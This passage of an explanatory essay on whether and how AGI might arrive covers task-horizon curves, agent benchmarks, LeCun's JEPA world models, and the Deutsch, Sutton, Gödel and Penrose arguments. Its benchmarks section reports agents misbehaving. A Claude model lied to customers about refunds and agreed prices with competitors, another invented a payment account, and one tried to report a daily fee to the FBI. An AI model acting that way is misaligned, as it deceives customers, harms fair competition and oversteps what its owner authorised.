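This is the compounding-error formula with minutes in place of tokens. Both curves pass through 50% at the horizon, but they give different success rates for longer tasks. The table uses an assumed horizon of four hours and sets b to 1 in METR's curve.

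| Time a person needs | METR's curve | Ord's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 98% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 0.1% |

If Ord is right, an agent that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. That would explain why an agent can impress people in a demonstration and still be too risky to manage a company's accounts unsupervised.

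Like the compounding-error formula, Ord's curve doesn't account for error correction, so an agent that fixed its own mistakes would do better than the curve on long tasks. Ord observed that people's success in METR's data fell more slowly than his formula predicts, and suggested that people might be better than models at correcting earlier errors. He called the evidence suggestive, and it came from models that are now old. Measuring how current agents' success falls as tasks get longer would be a good test of how well they revise their work, but it requires many long tasks, which METR has lacked.

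### From benchmarks to jobs

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that even a perfect estimate of METR's horizon would exaggerate what agents can do at work, because benchmarks need tasks that a computer can score, which favours tidy ones. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where agents handled much shorter tasks than the benchmark trend implies. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecast.

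Real work is harder partly because it involves other people. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to order stock, set prices and avoid running out of money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, averaged about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, more than the one person who tried. But its worst run sold almost nothing. Agents misread delivery dates, sent staff to unpack goods that hadn't arrived and then failed to recover. One decided that the daily fee was a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. These failures didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so a larger window wouldn't necessarily have prevented them.

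Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It found unusual products that customers requested, but it sold metal cubes at a loss, invented a payment account and let people talk it into discounts. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were staff, it agreed that a staff discount made no sense and announced that it would end the discount, but soon offered it again. The shop lost money. In a second phase, newer models with better record-keeping tools mostly made a profit, though staff could still talk them into bad deals.

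By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could turn $500 into about $8,000 over a year in a later version of the simulation. Andon Labs reported that the model had lied to customers about refunds and agreed prices with competitors. It had been told to maximise its money, and a clear goal like that can leave out things the owner cares about.

In freelance work, an agent also has to guess the client's standards. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 with 240 paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Half of them had taken a professional more than 11 hours. The best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. Many of the other submissions were incomplete or looked amateurish, and some files wouldn't open. The 2.5% figure is for 2025 agents and doesn't indicate how well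 Astra would do.

Models have improved much faster at using a computer through its screen. On OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, the best model completed 12% in 2024, compared with 72% for people. By early 2026, developers were reporting scores around the human level on a corrected version. A program can check the end state of these tasks, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

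Large software projects can have the same advantage. In July 2026 Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, moved from the programming language Zig to Rust. Even a large translation like this suits agents, because the old version defines what the new one should do and its tests reveal many differences within minutes. Designing Bun in the first place, by contrast, involved deciding what programmers would want.

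### Doing research and judging it

Research combines both kinds of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two then-unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. But they knew the questions better than any other reviewer would, and the outcome fits METR's finding about evaluation design.

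People still do most of the directing where agents are most useful. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, much of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that its index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

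The results so far follow a rough pattern:

| Work | Is the goal clear? | How soon does feedback come? | How much judgement does it need? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing or translating software with good tests | Yes | Seconds or minutes | Little | Often succeeds |
| Unfamiliar games | Hidden, but fixed | After every move | Little | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Running a small shop | Mostly | Days or weeks | Some, especially about whom to trust | Early losses, later profits |
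| Freelance projects | Only in the client's brief | Usually on delivery | A lot | 2.5% acceptable in 2025 |
| Designing evaluations and doing open-ended research | No | Weeks or months | A great deal | No useful evaluations, both research results rejected |

The three features tend to go together, so the table can't show which matters most. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that agents can cope with an unknown goal if feedback is quick, and the shop suggests that they can cope with slower feedback if they have good records. Judgement is the hardest to separate from the other two, because people acquire much of it from years of slow feedback, such as a rejected paper or a lost client. An agent would have to wait for that kind of feedback too, however quickly it could run experiments.

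## Does general intelligence require learning from the physical world?

Agents that can play an unfamiliar game on a screen still can't reliably clear a dinner table. Yann LeCun thinks this gap matters for intelligence in general. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that no robot can yet do what a cat can. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that he called LLMs a dead end and argued that AI has to learn intuitively how the world works, as babies do.

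### Four years of seeing

LeCun compares the text on the public internet with what a small child sees. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and LeCun estimates that its optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes of visual data over 16,000 waking hours. Public internet text comes to about the same number of bytes, while people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube roughly every 30 minutes. LeCun concludes that training only on text can't produce human-level intelligence.

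His figure for the optic nerves is reasonable but uncertain. In early 2024 he used 20 megabytes a second, which made the child's total ten times larger. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, which is about 2.5 megabytes a second for both eyes.

A bigger problem is that the two totals are about equal, so they don't show that text is insufficient. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports LeCun's stronger claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all online text. Byte counts can't establish that, because they measure how much data arrives, not how much anyone can learn from it. If bytes determined how much a child learns, hearing speech would hardly matter, because four years of it at 20,000 words a day would take up only about 175 megabytes as text, less than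 a 600,000th of LeCun's figure for sight.

Critics also point out that video is highly redundant, since each moment looks much like the one before. LeCun answers that learning by prediction depends on redundancy. Random noise has none, and nobody can learn anything from it. He could add that the retina has already compressed the signal, from over 100 million light-sensitive cells to about a million nerve fibres. His answer is good, but it means the structure in the data matters more than the quantity, and the byte count doesn't measure structure.

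People blind from birth are a harder case for LeCun, because they reach full intelligence without any of those 10^14 bytes. But they still touch, hear and move through the world, so they fit the broader belief of AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta, that "real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world." Their example shows that a child can develop full intelligence without sight, but not whether a child could do so without any physical experience.

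### The object on the table

LeCun's argument from the byte count also needs the premise that text leaves out some of what children learn by watching. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explained this, because it is too obvious to write down. He predicted that a model trained on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000".

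GPT-3.5 could answer the question correctly before the end of that year. People rarely state the rule, but they write about drinks spilling when someone bumps a table and about luggage on moving trains, and a network can evidently infer the rule from such descriptions. The prediction has become famous, so newer models have probably been trained on text about it, and the original question is no longer a useful test.

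LeCun was wrong about what text contains, but knowing a rule differs from having a physical skill. An object stays put on a moving table only while friction can keep up with the table's acceleration:

maximum acceleration = friction coefficient × 9.8 m/s²

With a friction coefficient of 0.4, an object slides if the surface under it accelerates faster than about 3.9 m/s², which is how a magician can pull a tablecloth out from under the plates. An LLM can learn this formula from a textbook and apply it. Judging by sight how hard to push a wet glass on a particular table is a different skill, and a textbook doesn't let the model see the glass or practice pushing it.

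LeCun has a separate objection to models that also train on images and video.

### Why predicting pixels is difficult

A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them. The number of possible video frames, even at a small size of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 levels for each of three colours, has over 470,000 digits, so no model can list a probability for each frame.

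It could instead output one predicted frame, but this goes wrong when the future is uncertain. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A certain pixel on the left will be 1 if the ball goes that way and 0 if it doesn't. If training penalises the squared error, the best prediction p minimises:

0.5 × (1 − p)² + 0.5 × p²

The minimum is at p = 0.5, so the model learns to predict a faint ball on each side, which never happens.

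LeCun says that generative methods, which produce the data itself, work for language because it is discrete, but fail on continuous, noisy data. AMI's launch statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), adds that much of what sensors record is unpredictable. The orbit network is some evidence for LeCun's view, since dividing positions into tokens was one reason it failed to learn Newton's law.

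But "fail" is too strong. Modern video generators avoid the blur by producing one possible future at a time instead of an average of them all, and their videos are often sharp and realistic. A fairer objection is that they waste computation on irrelevant details. A robot reaching for a cup doesn't need to predict how the curtain behind the cup will move. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning with generated pixels took about four minutes per action, compared with about 16 seconds for a model built on LeCun's alternative.

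### Predicting a representation instead

LeCun set out that alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in 2022. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a camera image. For a robot, the method works like this:

1. **Encode the scene.** A network called the encoder turns the current image into a representation, z.
2. **Predict the next representation.** A second network takes z, the position of the robot's arm and a proposed action, and predicts what z will be after the action. It doesn't have to predict the pixels, so the representation can leave out the curtain.
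3. **Compare and adjust.** The robot acts, the encoder processes the new image, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual representations.
4. **Prevent collapse.** If the encoder gave every scene the same representation, every prediction would be perfect and useless. Developers can stop this by training the encoder beforehand and then freezing it, or by adding a penalty that makes the representations spread out.
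5. **Plan.** The user supplies a picture of the goal. The system simulates many sequences of actions, keeps the best, tries variations on them, and chooses the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal:

best actions = the sequence that minimises |predicted final z − z of the goal|

The robot then carries out the first part of the plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

This method shares a problem with the ones it is meant to replace. To look several steps ahead, the model has to feed its predictions back in as inputs, so errors can build up, as LeCun argues they do when language models predict tokens. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to predict only two steps ahead from their own outputs didn't reliably get better at reaching around an obstacle as they got larger. Training them to predict ten steps ahead largely fixed this.

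A JEPA model that makes only one prediction for each action also tends towards the average outcome. HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* describes a remedy that LeCun and two co-authors proposed in a preprint. Suppose a boat steers left across a river and a current the model couldn't detect carries it two metres further downstream than predicted. To work out where the boat would have gone if it had steered right, the system adds the same two metres to its prediction for that action. This is a good approximation over short periods, when the effects of steering and current roughly add together.

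### From internet video to a robot arm

Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, while LeCun was its chief AI scientist. The model's encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video, and Meta then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. In laboratories that were not in the training data, arms using the model picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. The researchers helped by supplying pictures of intermediate goals as well as the final one.

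Its successor, RoboJEPA, came out in October 2026. The largest version has 8 billion weights and learned from about 6,700 hours of actions by 12 types of robot. Zholus and colleagues gave it only a picture of the finished task. They also tested Physical Intelligence's π0-FAST and π0.5, which take written instructions and are built on models pretrained on images and text.

| Success rate on a real robot arm | Grasp an object | Lift it | Pick it up and place it |
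|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues say the figures aren't directly comparable, because the models received different kinds of goals and different training. The zero for π0.5 is probably misleading, because the model put objects in the right place more than half the time, which normally involves lifting them. The researchers suspect it did badly when told to "lift" because that verb is rare in the robot data it trained on. If so, the weakness was in connecting the word to the action, and a picture of the goal avoids that problem.

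RoboJEPA also improved predictably with more computation, as LLMs do. In simulation, its abilities appeared in a plausible order: models first learned to move the arm, then to move while holding something, then to get around an obstacle. None could push an object towards a target until training reached about 10^22 calculations. However, the prediction error was approaching a floor that more computation alone wouldn't lower, so further progress may depend on more or better robot data.

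*La-JEPA* (2026) provides more direct evidence on whether a robot benefits from a language model. On 20 simulated tasks, this small model succeeded 95.2% of the time in standard conditions and 56.5% when the scenes varied randomly. Those rates were 15.3 and 19.6 percentage points higher than those of JEPA-WAM, which is built on a pretrained Qwen language model. A robot evidently doesn't need language pretraining to do well on such tasks. Both systems use JEPA, but they differ in more than pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

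### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. The following March, his new company raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03b for alternative AI approach* (2026) described the company as a test of his belief that LLMs fall short of human-level reasoning.

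By December 2026, the company's only public results appeared to be research papers, the most substantial of which is H-JEPA. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) also credits AMI with RoboJEPA, but the RoboJEPA paper lists the work as done at Meta. Mahmoud Assran, one of the paper's senior authors, has since joined AMI.

Planning far ahead in small steps is difficult, so *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPA models, each predicting further into the future than the one below. The top level makes a rough plan and passes its first predicted state down as a goal for the next level. Each level does the same until the bottom one chooses actual movements. Similarly, a person can plan a trip to the airport without first deciding where to put each foot.

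They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. With one level, the robot reached the goal 18% of the time. With three levels, it succeeded 73% of the time, and planning took less computation. The higher levels retained the robot's location but not the positions of its legs, although nobody had specified which details to drop. Leg positions change too quickly to predict far ahead, so the training favoured representations without them. This is good evidence for LeCun's idea that a model can learn which details to ignore.

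On a block-pushing task, however, adding a third level made performance much worse, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on recordings of real robots, but they tested it by comparing its plans with the recordings, not by using it to control a robot. Nothing AMI has published comes near the abilities of a cat, though AMI is only about a year old, so its lack of products proves little.

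### Robots and cars that use language models

Other companies are adding physical abilities to the kind of model LeCun rejects. According to Sacra, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics adds movement as another type of output to an existing multimodal model, and Google partners with robot makers including Boston Dynamics.

Language is useful to a robot partly because people use it to give instructions. Someone who wants the kitchen tidied usually can't supply a photograph of the result, which RoboJEPA needs. A model can also learn from text that milk goes in the fridge. Robot systems built on LLMs still need recordings of robots in action, so they don't show that text is enough. But they do count against the claim that LLMs are a dead end, because developers are using LLMs as a starting point for physical learning.

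Self-driving cars give similarly mixed evidence. LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, which no machine can do. But Waymo said in early 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 driverless rides a week. Its software combines a model that processes data from cameras, radar and lasers with a vision-language model trained using Gemini. Waymo's cars show that a machine can handle a difficult physical task without LeCun's architecture. However, they rely on detailed maps and vast amounts of driving data, so they don't show that a machine can learn to drive as quickly as a person.

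Tests of intuitive physics have favoured JEPA more clearly. In February 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, showed models pairs of videos, one of which contained something physically impossible, such as a ball vanishing behind a screen. A model passed if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video. The first V-JEPA got 98% right on one such test, while models that predicted pixels and LLMs that could process video were closer to the 50% expected from guessing. The LLMs had to answer in words, though, so the methods differed. On a harder version, IntPhys 2, most models of mid-2025 did no better than chance, while people were nearly perfect. Both sets of results are too old to show how well current models understand videos.

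### Are language models already world models?

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that LeCun has set up a false choice, because LLMs are a restricted kind of world model. In the usual formal definition, a world model has a set of possible states, a set of actions and a rule for how each action changes the state. Dubois fits an LLM into this scheme as follows:

- The state is the text so far.
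- The action is choosing a token.
- The rule is that the chosen token goes on the end of the text.

This is formally correct but proves very little, because the rule in this scheme is so trivial that a typewriter follows it too. The only interesting part of an LLM is how it chooses the token, and the formal definition assigns that choice to the agent, not the world model. Dubois acknowledges that an LLM mixes the two roles.

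The Othello network's internal representation of the board gives him a better argument. He concludes that tokens are only a model's input and output, and that LeCun's criticism doesn't apply to the model's internal representation. However, the taxi network's map shows how poor such a representation can be.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains more convincingly how next-token prediction can teach a model about actions. To predict what follows "she pushed the glass off the table, and it", the model has to predict a consequence. If the text describes broken glass first and then says "because she had", the model has to infer the action. A text that describes a goal and then what someone did to achieve it teaches the model to choose actions. The training objective is the same in each case, but how much a model learns about the world this way depends on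 what people have written.

Dubois also claims that a continuous path leads from LLMs to JEPA:

| Method | What the model learns to predict | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | The next token | Internet text |
| Multi-token prediction | Several upcoming tokens | Internet text |
| Future-summary prediction | A compressed summary of later text | Internet text, lightly processed |
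| Next-latent prediction | The model's own next internal state | Internet text |
| JEPA | The representation of what follows an action | Observations paired with actions |

The first four steps look continuous, but the last is a jump. Dubois estimates the available data at about 10^9 samples for JEPA and 10^13 tokens for LLMs, and calls this step "the true break". This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that the path has no discontinuous jump. The drop in data may be smaller than it looks, since a sample with an image holds more information than a token, and V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from ordinary video and needed recorded actions only later.

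RoboJEPA's design supports Dubois on architecture. Its predictor is a transformer that predicts what comes next in a sequence, and part of its training uses teacher forcing, as LLM training does. Methods and hardware built for language models are therefore useful for LeCun's alternative, which weakens the claim that LLM research leads away from it. Dubois still agrees with LeCun that current LLMs cannot plan in a learned model of the physical world.

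*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite side, arguing that next-token training never forces a model to keep its internal states consistent, so any world model it acquires will be fragile. The researchers invented FLUX, a game described entirely in written rules, and turned the rules into a simulator. Agents that practised in the simulator, with access to the game's exact state, won about 79% of the time, compared with 11% for LLMs that played from text.

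The comparison can't isolate the effect of a world model, because the winning agents had also practiced the game. The experiment even provides some evidence that a world model can be built from text, since the written rules contained everything the simulator needed. An LLM agent that wrote such a simulator for itself, as Astra did with the maze game, would have had an explicit world model too.

### Does AGI need physical skill?

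None of the ten domains in the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues covers movement. A system could get full marks in all ten, including vision and hearing, without ever handling an object. Under OpenAI's work-based definition, the answer depends on how much valuable work is physical and whether robots count as part of the system.

LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised too. He accepts that LLMs are strong where language supports reasoning, as in programming, mathematics and law. If AGI means doing that sort of work, it doesn't require robots that can match a cat.

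Melanie Mitchell doubts that thinking can be neatly separated from physical life. In a 2024 article in *Science*, she noted that many researchers who study biological intelligence are sceptical that a machine without a body could capture just the "cognitive" part of intelligence. Psychologists have found that people's thinking draws on bodily and emotional experience. Someone deciding whether a sofa will fit up a staircase may imagine turning it, and Einstein's thought about a falling man depended on knowing what falling is like.

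Stephen Hawking worked on theoretical physics for decades while almost completely paralysed, so people can evidently reason without being able to act physically. But he had already spent about twenty years learning about the world through a working body, so his case can't show whether a mind could develop without that experience.

Machines also don't necessarily have to think the way people do. Astra can solve research-level physics problems without a body, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Mitchell's doubt. A weaker form could still be right about work such as designing a tool that is comfortable to hold. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise similar models, one with video and robot data and one without, and giving both the same written problems about everyday objects. If the first model did clearly better on problems neither had seen before, physical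 experience would be adding something to its thinking that the text had not.

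## Does AGI require a deeper theory of intelligence or new physics?

Engineers know how to add cameras and robot arms to a language model. Some critics think AGI needs something that nobody yet knows how to add, or that no computer could have. They make three separate claims:

- **People must understand intelligence before they can build it.** If this is true, every current approach to AI will fall short, but a computer could run an AGI once somebody had the right theory.
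- **The brain uses physics that no computer can reproduce.** In that case no program could match it, and LLMs would be no worse off than any other software.
- **Learning human-like intelligence from data would take impossibly long.** This would rule out LLMs and every other system trained on examples of human behaviour, but not a program that somebody designed in another way.

None of these claims is specifically about LLMs.

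### A theory of how people create explanations

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, made the best-known case that building AGI first requires a theory of how it works in his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks". In the abridged version that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published, he says that the search for AGI had made no progress in six decades. He counted computers' victories over chess champions as progress in a different field. The full essay, as quoted in a blog post titled *Aeon Magazine* (2014), compares building an AGI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough.

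The theory Deutsch wants would explain how people come up with explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people notice a problem, guess at an explanation and then look for what is wrong with the guess, rather than deriving theories from observations. Deutsch (2019) argues that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for adjusting probabilities in the light of evidence, can't produce the guesses. Suppose a detective has two suspects, the butler and the cook, and thinks they are equally likely to be guilty. The detective then finds a footprint that has a 10% chance of appearing if the butler did it and a 1% chance if the cook did. Updating raises the probability that the butler did it to 91%. If the gardener did it, updating will never reveal this, because the gardener was not one of the suspects.

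A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* mentions a partial remedy, which is to reserve some probability for "other hypotheses". The detective would then notice that neither suspect fits the evidence well, but would still have to think of suspecting the gardener.

Deutsch also argues that nobody can produce an AGI by specifying the right outputs. A programmer who wanted a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together, couldn't list the acceptable answers without having already thought of them. Deutsch makes a similar objection to evolutionary algorithms, which generate many programs and keep the best. He argues that any automatic test for picking out the intelligent programs would itself have to be intelligent.

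But checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Lean can check a proof nobody had thought of before. Another commenter points out that a computer could also test proposed explanations of dark matter against existing data. Countless bad explanations would fit the data, though, and no program can reliably pick the one a physicist would find illuminating. Deutsch's argument is therefore stronger for scientific theories than for mathematical proofs.

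His best-known example is also unfair to machine learning. He had seen thousands of dates, all beginning with "19", yet he was not surprised when dates began with "20", because he knew how calendars work. A program trained only on those dates would have been wrong, but one also trained on arithmetic and history could have predicted the change. LLMs are trained on text that includes many explanations of calendars.

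Deutsch thinks the missing theory could be a single idea. He reasons that because people can create explanations and apes can't, the information behind this ability must lie in the small genetic differences between them. But this doesn't show that a single idea would be enough. If intelligence needs four ingredients and chimpanzees have three, the genetic difference accounts only for the fourth, and an engineer starting from nothing needs all four. A human brain is also about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so someone could use the same comparison to argue for scaling.

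### Deutsch on language models

In Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that LLMs may have doubled his writing speed and that he hopes they continue to improve, but he thinks they're heading in "almost the opposite" direction from AGI. People want an AI program to do as it is told, but an AGI, in his view, would be a person and could decide that the task wasn't worth doing. He gives the example of a gardener, who has no fixed idea of the finished garden and keeps forming new ideas of what it should be while working on it.

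He also told his interviewers that the first sign of AGI would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not a machine.

Deutsch seems to have accepted a different kind of evidence in a public conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025. Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that had solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had worked on it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. If a larger GPT passed that test, its developers would have built an AGI without the theory that he considers a prerequisite. His claim that theory must come first is therefore a prediction that future results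 could prove wrong.

Passing Altman's test would also require a system to choose its own problems, which many definitions of AGI don't demand.

### The bitter lesson

The usual reply to Deutsch comes from Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI and found that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, until more general methods that could use more computation overtook them. He gives chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples, and names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

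According to *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024), Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaGo learned from about 160,000 human games before it practised against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became the stronger player without any human games to learn from, so leaving out what people knew about Go did no harm in the end.

Sutton's examples all had a clear measure of success, such as winning or recognising the right word. Deutsch argues that creating an explanation has no such measure. Sutton wanted researchers to build in methods of discovery instead of the contents of human minds, but people still need ideas to invent those methods. Deutsch could agree and say that the most important method is still missing. Sutton thinks LLMs lack a way of learning from experience, so his essay is a poor defence of them in particular.

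Sublime concludes that deep neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, while many of Sutton's readers conclude the opposite. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, agrees with Sublime and blames failed predictions of AGI on a misunderstanding of what intelligence requires, not a shortage of computing power. Bui describes neural networks as static function approximators, meaning they compute a fixed output for each input. This is true of one pass through a trained network, but it is less informative about an agent with notes and tools.

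### Steam engines and evolution

Engineers have sometimes built things long before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712. Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of how efficient a heat engine can be until 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Perhaps people will build AGI first and discover the theory of intelligence by studying it.

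But Newcomen had some relevant science. Experiments in the previous century had shown that air pressure could drive a piston into a vacuum, and his engine created the vacuum by condensing steam. Engine builders could also test a change by measuring how much water the engine raised per bushel of coal. AI researchers have many benchmarks but disagree about which measure general intelligence.

In other cases, theory came first. Physicists understood nuclear chain reactions before they built an atomic bomb, and nobody would have arrived at one by making ever larger charges of dynamite. Since theory comes first only some of the time, history doesn't settle whether it will for AGI.

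Evolution is a better example because it produced intelligence itself. Natural selection led to human minds without any understanding, so a theory of intelligence can't be strictly necessary. However, it had billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms to work with. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom also pointed out in 2012 that only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so they will always find that it did on their own planet, even if it fails to on nearly all others. Our existence therefore shows that blind trial and error can produce intelligence, but not how likely it is to do so.

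Taken together, these replies undermine the claim that AGI must wait for a theory. They don't show that LLMs can do without one.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could equal a human mind, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both relied on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

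The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could use to produce proofs. Take any such system, F, that covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement, G, that amounts to this:

G: "F cannot prove G."

If F could prove G, then G would be false and F would have proved a falsehood, which in this case would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true. Lucas and Penrose used this result as follows:

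1. Suppose a computer program, F, captures everything that a human mathematician can prove.
2. The mathematician's reasoning is consistent, and the mathematician knows that it is.
3. F is therefore consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it can't prove its own statement G.
4. The mathematician, knowing that F is consistent, can see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that F can't, which contradicts the first step. So no such program exists.

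Most logicians who have examined the argument reject the second step. Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can usually prove that conditional too. The mathematician can establish something F cannot only by knowing that F is consistent, and nobody could establish that by reading the code of a program as complicated as a brain. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. Paul Benacerraf concluded more modestly in 1967 that if a person's reasoning is a program, the person may be unable to know which one.

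Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that it led to a contradiction. Penrose replied to the objection that mathematicians make mistakes by saying that his argument concerns what they can establish in principle, once they have corrected those mistakes. But someone still has to know that no undiscovered contradiction remains.

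People also have blind spots like the one Gödel found in formal systems. Lucas can't assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" without contradicting himself, though everyone else can see that it's true. We wouldn't conclude from this that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

The argument also assumes that a machine mathematician would have to be consistent, and no LLM is. Alan Turing said in 1947 that if we expect a machine to be infallible, "it cannot also be intelligent". A program can guess, contradict itself and correct some of its mistakes, as people do. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit how good such a program can become at mathematics.

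### Physics beyond computation

If Penrose were right, something in the brain would have to do what no program can. The known laws of physics don't seem to provide it, so he proposed a new one. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two positions at once until a measurement finds it in one of them. Penrose suggested that gravity ends such combinations after a time of about:

τ ≈ ħ / E

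Here ħ is a small constant from quantum theory, and E measures how much the two arrangements differ gravitationally. A large object has a large E, so its combination ends almost at once. Penrose supposed that the outcome is not random and that no computer could calculate it. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the process happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons and other cells.

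The main physical objection is decoherence, the rapid breakdown of a quantum combination when it interacts with its surroundings. This is why most quantum computers need extreme cold. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that combinations in a warm, wet brain would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second or longer to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated times between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, which are still short compared with the time a thought takes.

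Finding long-lasting quantum effects in neurons would not be enough to show that Penrose is right, because an ordinary computer can simulate quantum mechanics as physicists know it, though often very slowly. His theory also requires gravity to end the combinations in a way that no computer can calculate, and no experiment has shown this.

Deutsch, an expert in quantum computing, draws the opposite conclusion. In 1985 he argued that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy, given enough time and memory. A brain is a finite physical system, so some program must be able to do whatever a brain does. Horgan asked him in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* whether a scientific solution to consciousness would involve quantum mechanics, and Deutsch said no. He told Sana's interviewers that a brain, a chess program and an LLM are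 equal as hardware and differ only in the program.

Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) suggests a simpler argument, that if a brain can think, a machine can too. Penrose could accept this, since his argument allows for a machine that uses the same exotic physics as the brain. Deutsch's version rules out such exotic physics, but only if the known laws of physics hold for brains, which Penrose denies. The case against Penrose therefore depends on the lack of evidence for his new physics and on the flaw in the argument from Gödel.

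Universality also doesn't guarantee a practical way to build AGI. Describing the exact state of just 300 quantum bits can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than an ordinary computer could ever store. An AGI almost certainly wouldn't need to copy a brain in such detail, but Deutsch's proof doesn't provide an easier method. It implies that a suitable program exists, but doesn't show that anyone can find it or that training an LLM would lead to it.

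### Is the mind too complex to model?

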